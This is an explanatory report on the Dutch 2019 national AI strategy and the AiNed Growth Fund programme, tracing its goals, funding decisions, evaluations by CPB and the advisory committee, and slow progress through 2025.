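# The Dutch Strategic Action Plan for AI (2019) and the AiNed programme: goals, money and results

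## What did the Dutch government set out to achieve in 2019?

The Dutch government's *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* (Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence, or SAPAI) is the first national AI strategy of the Netherlands. Mona Keijzer, then state secretary for economic affairs and climate policy, sent it to parliament on 8 October 2019. On the same day, 65 parties, including companies, research institutions and Keijzer's ministry, launched the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), a public-private network that was to carry out a large part of the plan.

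An investment programme called AiNed followed in 2021, with up to €276 million from the National Growth Fund. The fund has €20 billion of state money for public investment intended to raise long-term economic growth. An independent committee assesses the proposals and reports each year on their progress.

The cabinet used the European Commission's definition of AI, which covers systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some degree of autonomy to reach specific goals. The plan's examples are typical of 2019 and include image recognition for cancer diagnosis, translation software, navigation and traffic jam prediction.

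### Why the plan came when it did

The Netherlands was not among the first countries to draw up a national AI strategy, as at least 25 had one or had announced one by June 2019. The European Commission published a European strategy in April 2018, and in the same month all EU member states and Norway signed a declaration on AI. The Commission's coordinated plan of December 2018 asked each member state to work on its own plan. In a paper for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the cabinet put annual spending on AI research and applications at an estimated $30 billion each in the United States and China.

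Within the Netherlands, the push came from employers. In November 2018 the employers' federation VNO-NCW and several partners published the report "AI voor Nederland" (AI for the Netherlands), also called AINED, a name the later investment programme shares. A Taskforce AI then took up the cause, with members from VNO-NCW, Philips, IBM, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, the applied research organisation TNO and the economics ministry. The ministry's membership meant that the government took part in lobbying directed at itself. In July 2019 the taskforce's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* (Algorithms that work for everyone) argued that the country had to become a significant AI player because first movers in a data-driven economy collect most of the gains.

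The cabinet adopted this argument in SAPAI, warning that AI could produce a "winner-takes-all" or "winner-takes-most" dynamic, with a real chance that the Netherlands would become dependent on other parties. It said this could harm the country's economic security, autonomy and wellbeing. The chapter on competition explains that a large platform already has more data, more computing power and better-trained algorithms than a newcomer. Even a newcomer with a better algorithm loses if it lacks the data to train it, and each user who stays with the incumbent widens the gap.

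The only source the cabinet cited for its claim of urgency was "AI voor Nederland", a report from the organisations that were about to ask for public money. The competition chapter also draws on an economics ministry discussion paper about platform markets, and its reasoning there would hold without the employers' report. *Bedrijfsleven wil miljard in AI steken* (Business wants to put a billion into AI; Hueck and van Wijnen, 2019) reported VNO-NCW's view that the country lagged behind Germany, France and England, whereas the cabinet described an excellent starting position that the country now had to use.

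### Three tracks and eleven goals

The cabinet divided the plan into three tracks: capitalising on societal and economic opportunities, creating the right conditions, and strengthening the foundations. These English names come from the European Commission's February 2020 country report, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*.

Track 1 aims to use AI to help solve societal problems, make the best possible use of AI in the government's own work, and stimulate AI entrepreneurship. The cabinet acknowledged that companies would largely determine whether the Netherlands led or followed. Its own actions were modest. The foreign ministry would post six start-up liaison officers by 2020, in cities from San Francisco to Singapore. The justice and interior ministries had approved 21 feasibility studies in a competition for companies with ideas for AI in the public sector, and would choose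 which ones to take further in 2020.

Track 2 has four goals, which cover research, education, data, and connectivity with computing power. The education ministry would spend €18 million on a new national supercomputer at SURF, which provides computing for Dutch research. By the end of 2019, the NL AIC would draw up a proposal for an AI knowledge centre of European standing.

Track 3 covers public values and human rights, trust in AI, open markets with consumer protection, and security. Most of its actions were studies or positions to defend in Brussels. The cabinet would investigate whether regulators were equipped to supervise algorithms, and it argued for a European regulator that could impose obligations on dominant platforms in advance. A companion letter of the same day, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*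 (2019), covers the rights questions at more length. In it, the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, discussed only AI built for a single task because, she wrote, general AI existed only in theory. She hoped that human-centred AI could become an export and make the Netherlands one of the leaders in that field.

Only two of the eleven goals describe how the Netherlands should rank in Europe. Dutch AI research and innovation were to be "toonaangevend in Europa" (leading in Europe), and the country was to hold a "voorhoedepositie in Europa" (forefront position in Europe) in digital connectivity and computing power. The second goal is weaker on computing power, which appears in the chapter heading but not in the summary chart at the front of the plan. According to the chapter, the capacity available in the Netherlands and Europe was possibly insufficient for the country's AI ambitions.

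### Where the country stood

The plan contains more baselines than targets. For companies, the cabinet used as its baseline a 2018 count by StartupDelta, a government-backed start-up organisation, which found just over 300 AI-driven start-ups and scale-ups (young, fast-growing firms) with more than 9,000 full-time jobs in total.

A second baseline comes from the WBSO, a scheme that subsidises companies' research and development. In 2014 the scheme supported 2,789 projects whose descriptions contained an AI term, 1.8% of the total. By 2018 there were 7,491, or 5.8%. The cabinet cautioned that the count comes from an unvalidated word search, and that a project that mentions machine learning need not involve a company that develops it. The search terms included "autonoom" (autonomous), which also matches many things other than AI. The total number of WBSO projects fell by about 15% over those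 years, which raises the percentage somewhat. Even so, the number of matching projects rose to more than two and a half times its 2014 level, and only a very large change in fashionable wording could explain all of that growth.

In research, by contrast, the Dutch share of the world's AI publications had dropped from 4% to under 2%. The cabinet attributed this mainly to other countries starting to do much more. Dutch parties had won €61 million of the €986 million that the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme gave to AI-related projects from 2014 to 2017, about 6%. The cabinet calculated that keeping this share would bring in about €48 million a year.

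Universities also could not find or pay enough lecturers, so every university with a bachelor's degree in AI had capped enrolment for 2019–2020.

### The money

Four amounts circulated in October 2019, and they measure different things. The covering letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2019), contains none of them.

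The lowest is the best documented. In Annex 2 of SAPAI the cabinet estimated basic state funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year:

- €15 million to help companies take part in EU technology programmes
- €11 million from the economics ministry for TNO, public-private research and regional development companies
- €10 million from the defence ministry for security research at TNO
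- €5 million from other ministries
- €4 million through the education ministry and the research council NWO

This was an estimate of spending already under way. The supercomputer came on top, as a single outlay of €18 million.

The second amount, €64 million of state investment in 2019, comes from a ministry explanation reported by Computable, a Dutch IT trade magazine, on the day of the launch. The magazine gave no breakdown. Annex 2 also mentions a recent award of €19 million to six universities for research on how AI can strengthen human intelligence. Adding this to the €45 million gives exactly €64 million, while adding the supercomputer instead gives €63 million. The higher figure probably combines yearly funding with one of these one-off amounts, but it is unclear which.

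The government also wanted to double the public share. Keijzer spoke of raising investment in the short term but gave no year. The headline figure was about €2 billion over seven years from government and business together. Hueck and van Wijnen had reported the day before that business would put in just over €1 billion over the same period and wanted a sizeable contribution from the state.

The headline total of €2 billion depends on using the higher starting figure of €64 million a year and doubling it from the first year. Annex 2 provides for neither. On those assumptions, the state would spend €128 million a year, or €896 million over seven years, and the €1 billion from business would bring the total close to €2 billion. With a starting figure of €45 million, the total would be nearer €1.6 billion.

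Only the supercomputer and, roughly, the existing €45 million a year were firm. Over seven years, that annual funding would have come to €315 million, less than a sixth of the headline €2 billion. The rest was hope, as some reports at the time made clear. Security Management's *Extra geld voor ontwikkeling kunstmatige intelligentie* (Extra money for the development of AI) described the cabinet as "wanting" to spend the €2 billion together with business. The Nederlandse AI Coalitie wrote in the action agenda published at its launch that it was preparing a considerable investment boost, but the agenda's budget chapter covers only the coalition's office, at about €1.2 million a year, half of it from the economics ministry.

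Computable reported that in 2020 the cabinet gave the coalition an extra €23.5 million for 2020–2024, less than €5 million a year. Doubling even the lower baseline would have taken an extra €45 million a year. The cabinet was looking elsewhere for larger sums. According to Annex 2, the economics and finance ministers were studying an investment fund to strengthen the country's earning capacity. This idea became the National Growth Fund.

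Some of the larger sums in the plan are not specifically for AI. SAPAI describes one scheme as a yearly pot of personal budgets for training in general, open to anyone below the state pension age and replacing an existing tax deduction. The European Commission's country report describes the same scheme as €200 million for training in AI and digital skills.

### Which goals could be tested

The economics ministry commissioned a one-page map of the goals, De Argumentenfabriek's *Doelenkaart Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), which lists 25 subgoals under eleven main goals. None of the subgoals contains a number or a date. The numbers are in the plan's running text and list of actions, spread very unevenly over the goals.

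| Track | Goal | What SAPAI offers to test it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solutions to societal problems | Dated actions, such as a defence vision on AI in 2020 |
| 1 | Best use of AI in government | Two experiments in 2019; no measure of "best" |
| 1 | AI entrepreneurship | Baselines for start-ups, jobs and R&D projects; 200 SMEs using innovative IT by 2020 |
| 2 | Research leading in Europe | Baselines for publications and EU funding; no target |
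| 2 | Education and talent | Enrolment caps as a baseline; no target for graduates |
| 2 | More usable data | No baseline or target |
| 2 | Forefront in connectivity and computing power | An €18 million supercomputer; no ranking |
| 3 | Public values and human rights | Studies, some with dates |
| 3 | Trust in AI | A €2.3 million research call; no target level of trust |
| 3 | Open markets and consumer protection | Positions to argue in the EU |
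| 3 | Security | Two studies |

The goals for entrepreneurship are the easiest to check. The cabinet wanted the number of AI start-ups and scale-ups to rise "fors" (sharply) from a baseline of 300, so a later count can at least show whether it rose. It is unclear whether an increase of, say, 40% would be sharp. The cabinet also wanted a sharp rise in AI use among small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), but gave no figure for how many used AI in 2019. The target of 200 SMEs is also looser than it seems, because it covers innovative IT of any kind, "including AI".

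Comparing later shares of publications or EU funding with the 2019 figures would partly test the research goal. "Leading in Europe" cannot be measured this way, because the cabinet named no ranking, no rival countries and no year. Computable reported before the launch that the government expected about twenty AI research labs at Dutch universities between 2020 and 2023, with nine already running. That number would have been a better measure, but SAPAI mentions only the nine existing labs and its list of actions sets no target for the rest.

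For data and most of track 3, a reader can check whether the ministries carried out the actions they listed, but not whether those actions worked. For example, the plan lists a study of regulators' powers but gives no way to tell whether supervision became effective. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since a numerical target for human rights would be odd. It is harder to excuse for data sharing or computing power, where the plan could have included a count or a capacity figure. The cabinet promised to revise the plan every year, which would have given it a chance to add such figures.

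The coalition, NL AIC, set the most specific targets of October 2019. It wrote that it would consider itself successful if, within three years, participants had built and tested ten AI applications, 400 extra researchers were working on AI at Dutch institutions, and Dutch AI start-ups ranked in the European top three. It also wanted the enrolment caps gone by the start of a following academic year. These were not cabinet commitments, and the top-three target again lacks a named ranking. But a director-general of the economics ministry signed the agenda's foreword with the director of VNO-NCW, so the ministry was at least publicly associated with the targets.

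## How much money did AiNed get, and what did it promise?

The National Growth Fund awarded AiNed €189 million in steps between 2021 and 2024. That is 68% of the €276 million ceiling the cabinet announced in April 2021, and 55% of the €345 million the applicants had requested for a two-year first phase. Their full plan ran to 2027 and would have taken €1.05 billion from the fund.

### The proposal

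According to *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (du Chatenier and Netten, 2022), a grant decision by the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), Keijzer submitted the plan to the fund in September 2020, and it reached the advisory committee in January 2021. The economics ministry applied jointly with the NL AIC, which by then had more than 400 participants. Because the economics minister also managed the fund, together with the finance minister, the independent committee's judgment mattered a good deal. The two ministers told parliament in *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën* (Government of the Netherlands, 2021) that they checked the committee's choices only for conflicts with cabinet policy.

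The applicants planned three phases with a total budget of €2.1 billion, half of it from the fund. This is close to the €2 billion over seven years that had circulated in October 2019. The committee was considering only the first phase, with a total budget of €698 million. CPB, the government's independent economic forecaster, asked how the applicants had arrived at €2.1 billion (CPB, 2021). They answered that they had scaled it to public investment in the leading AI countries, and had also considered the available private money and how much work Dutch research institutions could absorb. They had not added up the costs of planned activities.

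The plan was meant to remove five bottlenecks:

- **Innovation:** companies and public bodies had too few innovative applications.
- **Knowledge base:** AI talent was scarce.
- **Labour market:** too few people had the skills to work with AI.
- **Society:** the social and legal rules for AI were unclear.
- **Data sharing:** organisations shared too little data.

To address these, the applicants proposed twelve instruments, nearly all of them subsidies for which consortia would compete. To judge whether each one justified state money, CPB asked whether it would produce something useful that companies had no reason to pay for themselves.

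| Instrument | Total cost (€m) | Asked from fund (€m) | CPB's view of state funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough chain projects | 105 | 36.8 | Could not judge; case looked weak |
| Exploratory chain projects | 30 | 15 | Could not judge |
| InnovationLabs | 100 | 35 | Could not judge |
| ELSA labs | 40 | 24 | Justified |
| Bringing research to market | 50 | 25 | Possibly justified; doubts about design |
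| Curriculum development | 60 | 48 | Need not shown |
| Training and retraining | 60 | 33 | Need not shown |
| AI talent programme | 75 | 52.5 | Justified |
| Regional hubs and their partners | 30 | 21 | Possibly justified; doubts about design |
| Small exploratory ("impulse") projects | 40 | 16 | Could not judge |
| European knowledge networks | 20 | 14 | Justified |
| European innovation programmes | 80 | 20 | Probably justified |

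Programme management accounted for the remaining €8 million, €5 million of it from the fund.

ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, passed the test because such knowledge is useful to society but hard to sell. Training failed it, because companies that complain of a skills shortage have a strong reason to train their own staff. For the chain projects and InnovationLabs, in which companies develop or apply AI together with researchers, the result depended on selection criteria that the applicants had not yet settled. The breakthrough chain projects looked weakest, because they would use fairly mature technology and most of the benefit would go to the partners.

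CPB also questioned SAPAI's "winner-takes-all" argument, which holds for companies such as Google and Facebook but much less for a bank's fraud detection or a factory's internal planning, where a company has to fit the AI to its own operations. Where good foreign AI is for sale, the applicants needed to explain why buying it was not enough.

### The growth estimate

The applicants put the potential effect of AI on the Dutch economy at 1.6% of GDP in 2030, or €14.5 billion. They took the figure from a study by the consultancy McKinsey, which combined five effects: 2.2% from higher productivity, 0.2% from trade and 0.4% from gains in wellbeing, minus 0.5% for the cost of introducing AI and 0.6% for harms such as unemployment. (The rounded figures add up to 1.7%.)

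This is an estimate for AI as a whole. Much of the effect would occur without AiNed, and gains in wellbeing such as extra leisure do not directly enter GDP. CPB therefore called the figure an overestimate and very uncertain. SEO, an outside research bureau, estimated the effect of the programme itself at 0.12–0.15% of GDP in 2030 and 0.08–0.11% in 2040 (Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, *Expert rapporten eerste beoordelingsronde 2021*, 2021). At the GDP implied by the applicants' numbers, the 2030 estimate is €1.1–1.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of the original claim.

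SEO's estimate assumed that all three phases would go ahead with the full €1.05 billion. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the money, which is a crude assumption, €189 million would add only 0.02–0.03% of GDP in 2030.

The committee knew all this, and according to the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Rapport eerste beoordelingsronde* (2021), the applicants also knew their figure was too high. The committee still rated AiNed's effect on GDP as "high". FoodSwitch, a food innovation plan in the same round, scored only "medium" despite an estimated effect of up to 0.4–0.45% of GDP in 2040, because the committee could not see which obstacles it would remove. AiNed's rating seems to reflect general confidence in AI more than the size of the estimate.

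When the cabinet announced its decision in April 2021, after the 1.6% figure had been criticised, the NL AIC still wrote that an approach like AiNed's could drive significant growth in GDP, "potentially 1.6%".

### Targets for 2027

The research funder NWO, which runs several of AiNed's subsidy rounds, described what the programme was to achieve by 2027. Granted AI's *AiNed Growth Fund Programme*, a grant listing, reproduces the text. By that year:

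- the number of SMEs developing or adopting AI has doubled
- data sharing between companies and government for AI has become much simpler
- AI knowledge has improved greatly at all levels of education, business and society
- solutions are available for developing reliable, human-centred AI systems
- Dutch companies have developed AI products, processes and services with international impact

Only the SME target contains a number, and it is a ratio without a starting count, the same gap as in SAPAI. The wording is also so broad that a shop that subscribes to an AI tool appears to count as much as a firm that builds one.

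The data target was doubtful from the start. CPB found that many companies do not share data, even where sharing is legal, because they are unsure what the law allows. ELSA labs could reduce some of that uncertainty, but the committee wrote that the problem was too large for AiNed to solve and that the applicants agreed.

NWO also describes AiNed as propelling the Netherlands into the leading group of AI countries, but doesn't name a ranking. SEO put the Netherlands 14th for investment. The committee questioned whether the goal was realistic even if everything went well, given what other countries were spending, and would already consider it a success if the country kept up well. Cees Oudshoorn, the director of VNO-NCW and chair of the coalition's strategy team, was much more ambitious. In the NL AIC's statement, he welcomed a plan for getting the Netherlands "up among the world's best".

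The targets were probably written for the full programme, because 2027 is when the third phase was to end. NWO still listed them after it had begun funding projects, though by then the fund had agreed to much less than the €1.05 billion.

In 2021 the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds told the applicants to carry out a baseline study. Its *AiNed* (2022) reported that the study was under way and would appear soon. The applicants had also worked out how to measure social and economic effects, with help from TNO, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) and the information company Relx. TNO later commissioned CBS's *Dutch AI monitor 2024* (2024), partly to monitor AiNed. When it came out, in the programme's fourth year, CBS was still developing methods for counting companies that make or use AI, and some of the figures were preliminary.

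### April 2021: a ceiling of €276 million

The cabinet followed the committee's advice in full. The Government of the Netherlands' English-language announcement, *Innovative projects given additional €1.35 billion boost* (2021), presented the €276 million as a grant to the coalition, but the letter to parliament called it a maximum. Only €44 million, or 16%, was a firm award. Another €44 million was conditional on progress in the first year, and the remaining €188 million was reserved, so the fund could later award all, part or none of it.

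| Decision | Awarded so far | Conditional | Reserved | Maximum for AiNed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | €44m | €44m | €188m | €276m |
| April 2022 | €160.5m | €44m | – | €204.5m |
| July 2024 | €189m | – | – | €189m |

The ceiling was already €69 million, or exactly 20%, below the request. The committee expected the applicants to save this amount by narrowing the programme and perhaps by getting larger contributions from others. It seems to have cut every instrument by the same percentage. The applicants had requested €110.5 million for the four instruments that the committee wanted to start at once (ELSA labs, the talent programme and the two European instruments), and the two sums of €44 million add up to about 80% of that.

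These were the same four instruments for which CPB had found state funding justified or probably justified. Another reason the committee liked the European ones was that Dutch money could attract more EU funding.

The committee was less impressed with the rest of the plan, and rated both its quality and its governance as "medium". The applicants had proposed 20 InnovationLabs at €5 million each, seven breakthrough chain projects at €15 million each and 100 smaller activities, at €500,000 each, to bring research to market. The committee asked why these were the right numbers and whether Dutch organisations could absorb so much money. Phase 1 was supposed to concentrate on four fields of application, but these were broad and restricted only one of the twelve instruments. The committee also asked what was going wrong in training, and for whom.

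The committee made fifteen recommendations for a revised plan. It advised the applicants to start with one or two fields of application, fewer regional hubs and a smaller budget, and to expand if the first results were good. It also wanted an independent foundation to run the programme, with the power to stop failing projects, because it feared that a coalition of hundreds of organisations would find it hard to choose. The applicants set up the foundation, and in June 2022 RVO granted it up to €3.3 million for programme management until the end of 2024, as du Chatenier and Netten set out. The foundation coordinates the programme, while the ministry and NWO distribute the research money through their subsidy schemes.

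### April 2022: €71.5 million lapses

The applicants came back for the whole €188 million. The committee recommended €116.5 million, and the rest returned to the fund for other projects. It treated the parts of the request very differently:

- **Knowledge base:** the full €41.2 million
- **People and skills:** €49.8 million of €55.9 million
- **Chain projects:** €5.5 million of €33.2 million
- **Networks and other items:** €20 million of €57.7 million

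Its main complaint was that the programme was still fragmented. The applicants had narrowed the content to six subjects, ranging from AI in devices to AI for the Dutch language, but they had kept all four fields of application (energy, health care, mobility and logistics, and the technical industry) and seven regional hubs. The plan also still contained more than ten instruments.

The applicants argued that the country needed several regional centres for AI to spread through the whole economy. The committee accepted this and welcomed the shorter list of subjects, but did not accept that the existing combination of subjects, fields and hubs was manageable. Both sides had a point, because AiNed had two aims that call for different programmes. Doubling the number of SMEs that use AI requires reaching firms all over the country, while joining the leading AI countries is more likely to require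 concentration. CPB had suggested in 2021 that a narrower programme could make the Netherlands the best at something instead of offering a bit of everything.

A large share of the cut fell on the chain projects, which are meant to get AI working where many organisations and systems depend on each other, such as a power grid that has to cope with solar panels, wind farms and electric cars. The applicants wanted six, along with some exploratory projects. The committee called the approach unproven and paid for one, as a policy experiment. It also cut the networks, partly because fewer chain projects meant less work for the hubs.

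The other reason was cost. The applicants wanted €8.1 million for the hubs, €10.1 million for the coalition's national network and €5.6 million for programme management, which the committee found high for a few years of organising. The committee also refused their request for a €15 million contingency reserve, arguing that a programme of many small grants cannot overrun like a construction project. The reserve made up about two fifths of the €37.7 million cut from networks and other items, so network activities lost less than that total suggests. The loss was still a risk for the SME target. In 2021 CPB had argued that the hubs, perhaps with a help desk, would reach small firms more effectively than chain projects, which are expensive and open only to companies that have already found partners. The committee asked the applicants not to cut the work of collecting and sharing lessons when they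 revised the network plan.

The committee also refused €6.1 million for a one-day course for 35,000 people, or about €174 each. It doubted that a single day would make much difference and saw little added value over the national AI course already online. It left the rest of the training budget intact. In 2021, both the committee and CPB had doubted the need for the training, but the applicants had since explained it better and aimed their plans at SMEs that adopt new technology early.

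The committee expected outside contributions to shrink along with the grant, so when €71.5 million of the grant lapsed, the total programme shrank by considerably more than that.

Citing a recent report by the WRR, the government's scientific advisory council, the committee also wrote that the country would realise AI's potential only with a structural effort by the state, and that the Growth Fund was not the right instrument for this. AiNed could give a temporary push, but even a successful chain project would need permanent money from elsewhere to continue. CPB had made a similar point in 2021 about the European knowledge networks. Dutch institutions already knew that taking part was valuable but lacked the funds to do more, and a few years of extra money would not necessarily change that.

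### July 2024: another €15.5 million lapses

The conditional €44 million was follow-up money for the first four instruments to start. By 2024 the applicants said these instruments needed less than planned, and they asked to spend €15 million of the €44 million on system breakthrough projects, the new name for chain projects.

The committee agreed to the smaller budgets but refused the €15 million. The Government of the Netherlands' *Aanvullende advisering over zes projecten Nationaal Groeifonds* (2024) explains that such projects had not been part of the conditional award, and that the committee was not convinced of their impact or their contribution to the country's earning capacity. AiNed also needed €0.5 million less for programme management because it had fewer projects to run. The cabinet awarded €28.5 million, which brought the total to €189 million.

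The explanation is short and includes no results from the chain project that the committee had approved in 2022 to test the approach. The applicants did not have a strong case either. They were asking to use money meant for something else on a type of work that the committee had already cut back once, at nearly three times the cost of the chain project.

Four other programmes asked the fund to convert money in the same round, and none of them lost any. Quantum Delta NL, the national quantum technology programme, received the full €272.8 million it requested. The cuts to AiNed don't reflect Dutch state spending on AI as a whole, because the fund still supported AI through other programmes. One of the four other programmes, the Nationaal Onderwijslab AI, develops AI for schools and secured €63 million, though most of it with conditions. The committee had also noted in 2022 that AI played a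 part in many other Growth Fund projects, including the health data programme Health-RI.

Some of the money comes from the EU. The European Commission's *AiNed en Applied AI Learning Communities* puts the contribution from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, at about €60 million. In return, the Netherlands must deliver, among other things, fellowships for AI researchers, four research and development grants and six learning communities. These closely match instruments that the Growth Fund had already agreed to pay for, so the €60 million probably covers part of the €189 million rather than adding to it.

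## What had AiNed delivered by 2026?

By the end of 2025, the economics ministry and its agencies had committed about half of AiNed's €189 million. Several of the largest projects were still waiting for a formal grant, and the programme had few finished results. The 2025 figures below come from the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Jaarverslag 2025* (annual report 2025), and the 2024 figures come from its *Jaarverslag 2024*.

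| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant money committed | €57.5m | €93.6m |
| Share of the €189m | 30% | 50% |
| Recipients' own contributions, pledged | €56.5m | €76.9m |
| Other subsidies | €7.6m | €178.1m |
| SMEs taking part | 96 | 161 |
| Large companies taking part | 8 | 15 |

An agency commits money when it issues a grant decision, but recipients get advances as their work progresses, so spending lags behind commitments. The committee gives no spending figure for AiNed, but across the whole fund recipients had spent about a quarter of their budgets by the end of 2024.

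Ministries and RVO supplied most of the data, usually after asking the consortia. The committee checked the data, partly in its regular talks with the ministries, but these checks were less thorough than an audit and missed some mistakes. For example, the 2024 report gives AiNed's committed money as €57.5 million in one place and €574.6 million in another. The second figure is more than three times the whole award.

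The jump in other subsidies is harder to explain. A year earlier, all the fund's projects together had reported only €49 million in such subsidies. The €178.1 million may include EU grants to large joint projects, since AiNed helps Dutch organisations join EU programmes, but the committee does not name a source.

The committee considered AiNed on schedule for its preparatory milestones and its partners' financial commitments. It expected work on concrete market results in 2026.

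### The instruments one by one

The InnovationLabs aim to bring AI applications for a particular sector to market faster. AiNed chose four from 70 proposals in 2024, for €25 million in total. One of them, FlexLab, uses AI to estimate demand on the electricity grid and manage energy locally where the grid is short of capacity. According to Computable, one of the other three works with combined data from several hospitals, another works on ship design and shipping, and the third works on language models that help traders with foreign rules and languages.

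In learning communities, companies and educational institutions teach working people to use AI on problems from their own jobs. AiNed awarded €16 million to five of 34 proposals, also in 2024. In one of the first cases, vocational colleges, universities and companies use AI to plan preventive maintenance of industrial control valves.

None of these nine projects had received its formal grant by the end of 2025. The grant decisions followed in the first quarter of 2026, at least a year after the selection, although the committee lists them among the results achieved in 2025. Funding had been announced well before it was committed. Computable reported €50 million for the labs and communities on top of an earlier €70 million, which together is about twice what the ministry had committed at the end of 2024. The committee's own amounts for the labs and communities add up to €41 million.

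Four ELSA labs received grants in the same quarter. AiNed had funded ELSA labs in earlier years, so these four may belong to a later round. The committee doesn't name them or give the total number.

Fellowship grants pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and are meant to attract AI talent and keep it in the Netherlands. Universities had received €17.7 million from AiNed by the end of 2024, some of it probably for fellowships. The committee does not say how many fellows there were, only that AiNed was preparing a second round in 2026.

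For SMEs, the main instrument is MIT-AI, the AI part of an existing subsidy scheme for innovation in small firms. By the end of 2025, more than 100 SMEs were developing AI innovations with its support. This is the clearest sign of activity in the programme, but not all of it is due to AiNed, because the scheme's first AI round used no Growth Fund money.

AiNed also supports the regional hubs and runs Breaking Barriers, which helps start-ups with obstacles to growth. The committee gives no results for the hubs or for the chain project that it approved as an experiment in 2022. For Breaking Barriers, it mentions only a plan to help more start-ups in 2026 and does not say how many had received help so far.

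At the end of 2024, the foundation that coordinates AiNed was the largest single recipient, with €21.3 million, or 37% of the committed money. That was more than went to universities or to SMEs, which had €11.1 million. The €21.3 million is probably not all overhead, because the committee's chart of money flows shows the hubs, the national network and Breaking Barriers next to the foundation's running costs.

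In the 2024 report, the committee also listed what AiNed should eventually produce:

- about 500 SMEs involved in bringing AI knowledge into practice
- about 40 AI innovations tested at least in a realistic setting
- about 40 start-ups that have grown into scale-ups
- 1,250 specialist AI students trained each year

Only the first target can be compared with a reported number. The 161 SMEs are about a third of the target, if taking part in any AiNed project counts. The committee's 2025 report gives no count for the other three. A low number of scale-ups would not be surprising at this stage, but a programme in its fifth year should be able to report how many students it has helped to train.

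### Behind the 2021 schedule

The cabinet had expected the fund to pay out the money much sooner. A 2021 payment schedule, *Budgettair overzicht (voorwaardelijk) toegekende NGF-projecten*, covers AiNed's first €88 million. Payments were to start at €4.4 million in 2021, peak at €26.4 million in 2024 and end in 2026. By the end of 2025, the fund would have paid out €83.6 million, or 95%.

This schedule covers only the first four instruments, including the ELSA labs and the talent programme. The InnovationLabs and learning communities are funded from the money awarded in 2022, so it would be unfair to judge them late by the 2021 schedule. It is fair to judge the ELSA labs by it, and four of them received their grants only in early 2026, when all but €4.4 million of the scheduled money should already have been paid.

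AiNed also appears to have spent less than planned overall. The four instruments alone were due to receive €66 million by the end of 2024. By then the ministry had committed €57.5 million for all of AiNed, and it must have paid out less than that.

The government has since postponed most of the spending. Rijksfinanciën's *Toekenningen en voorwaardelijke toekenningen*, an overview in the 2026 budget, spreads the €189 million over nine years. The largest amount, €36.7 million, falls in the sixth year, and the last four years account for 55% of the total. The committee gave AiNed's final year as 2029 in its report for 2024 and as 2030 in its next report.

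AiNed does not lose its grant because of the delay, since ministries can carry unspent Growth Fund money over to later years without limit. The delay may even have helped, because the logistics lab is built around large language models, which hardly any company was using in 2021. But companies ready to start in 2022 had to wait or go ahead without AiNed, and less time is left to learn from the first labs before the programme ends.

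### Why it took so long

Slow starts were common across the fund. The economics and finance ministries asked ABDTOPConsult, a group of senior civil servants who advise other parts of government, to find out why. Van Kempen (2025), in *Groeien in uitvoering* (Growing in implementation), traced much of the delay to the fund's initial choice to accept proposals with less detail than an ordinary subsidy application needs. This made the first decisions quick but left the detailed work until later, when the partners already thought they had the money.

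Several steps lay between the cabinet's decision and the first payment. Parliament had to approve the budget, which it does only at fixed times of the year. The ministry and the fund's managers had to agree on milestones, and many consortia had to set up a new legal entity. The ministry's lawyers then had to check whether each grant to a company was lawful under EU state-aid rules. A company that receives unlawful aid may have to repay it with interest, so consortia often did their own check. Many proposals were too abstract to check, so officials had to ask the consortia for details.

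Van Kempen also found that ministries were short of staff. One of the fund's largest projects had the equivalent of one and a half full-time officials guiding it.

The study is based mainly on interviews, with a closer look at ten projects that do not include AiNed. It was hardly an outside investigation, since two of the three secretaries on van Kempen's team came from the economics ministry, including one from the directorate that runs the fund, although they took part without instructions from their employer.

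The explanation partly fits AiNed. The coordinating foundation received its grant in June 2022, fourteen months after the cabinet's decision. The labs and learning communities have tailored grants, which van Kempen found especially slow because lawyers have no ready-made scheme to work from. MIT-AI used an existing scheme and was already supporting companies while the labs were still waiting.

However, state-aid checks and tailored grants can't fully explain why AiNed committed its money so slowly. The 6G programme Future Network Services, which develops the next generation of mobile networks, has the same ministry, agency and kind of grant. It started in 2024 and had committed all of its €61 million by the end of that year, when AiNed, which is three years older, had committed 30%.

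The most likely reason for the difference is how the two programmes were designed. The 6G programme had a fixed group of partners, and RVO could give each of them a grant directly. AiNed had more than ten instruments, and for nearly all of them it had to hold a competition and choose among dozens of proposals before it could start the legal work. The fragmentation that the committee criticised in 2022 probably made the programme slow as well as hard to manage. The committee added to the delay by not releasing most of the money until April 2022, but its caution was reasonable given the weaknesses of the first plan.

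The cabinet replied to van Kempen on 1 April 2026, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Nationaal Groeifonds voor het jaar 2026* (2026). The economics minister, Heleen Herbert, called the recommendations valuable and promised to take them into account, but did not mention deadlines or extra staff. She also wrote that most projects had made an energetic start, which is hard to reconcile with AiNed's record. Simpler state-aid checks would come too late for the first labs but could still help the second round of learning communities.

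### The dropped training target

AiNed was supposed to train 10,000 company employees. In 2025 the programme and the economics ministry agreed to drop this target and offer each company more tailored help instead. The stated aim was to make the training more effective.

This has some merit. Short courses can reach 10,000 people and change little, which was part of the committee's objection to the one-day course in 2022. A firm that gets help with its own data and machines may well learn more.

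No new measure has replaced the old one, so a later evaluator will have no number to judge AiNed against. The committee doesn't report how many employees AiNed had trained when it dropped the target, so there is no way to tell whether the programme could have met it. AiNed could have kept counting companies and employees and added a simple test of quality, such as whether a company still uses AI in its work a year after the training.

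According to Van Kempen, consortia are reluctant to name targets because they fear that a fast-moving market will make them unrealistic, but targets also impose some discipline on a project early on.
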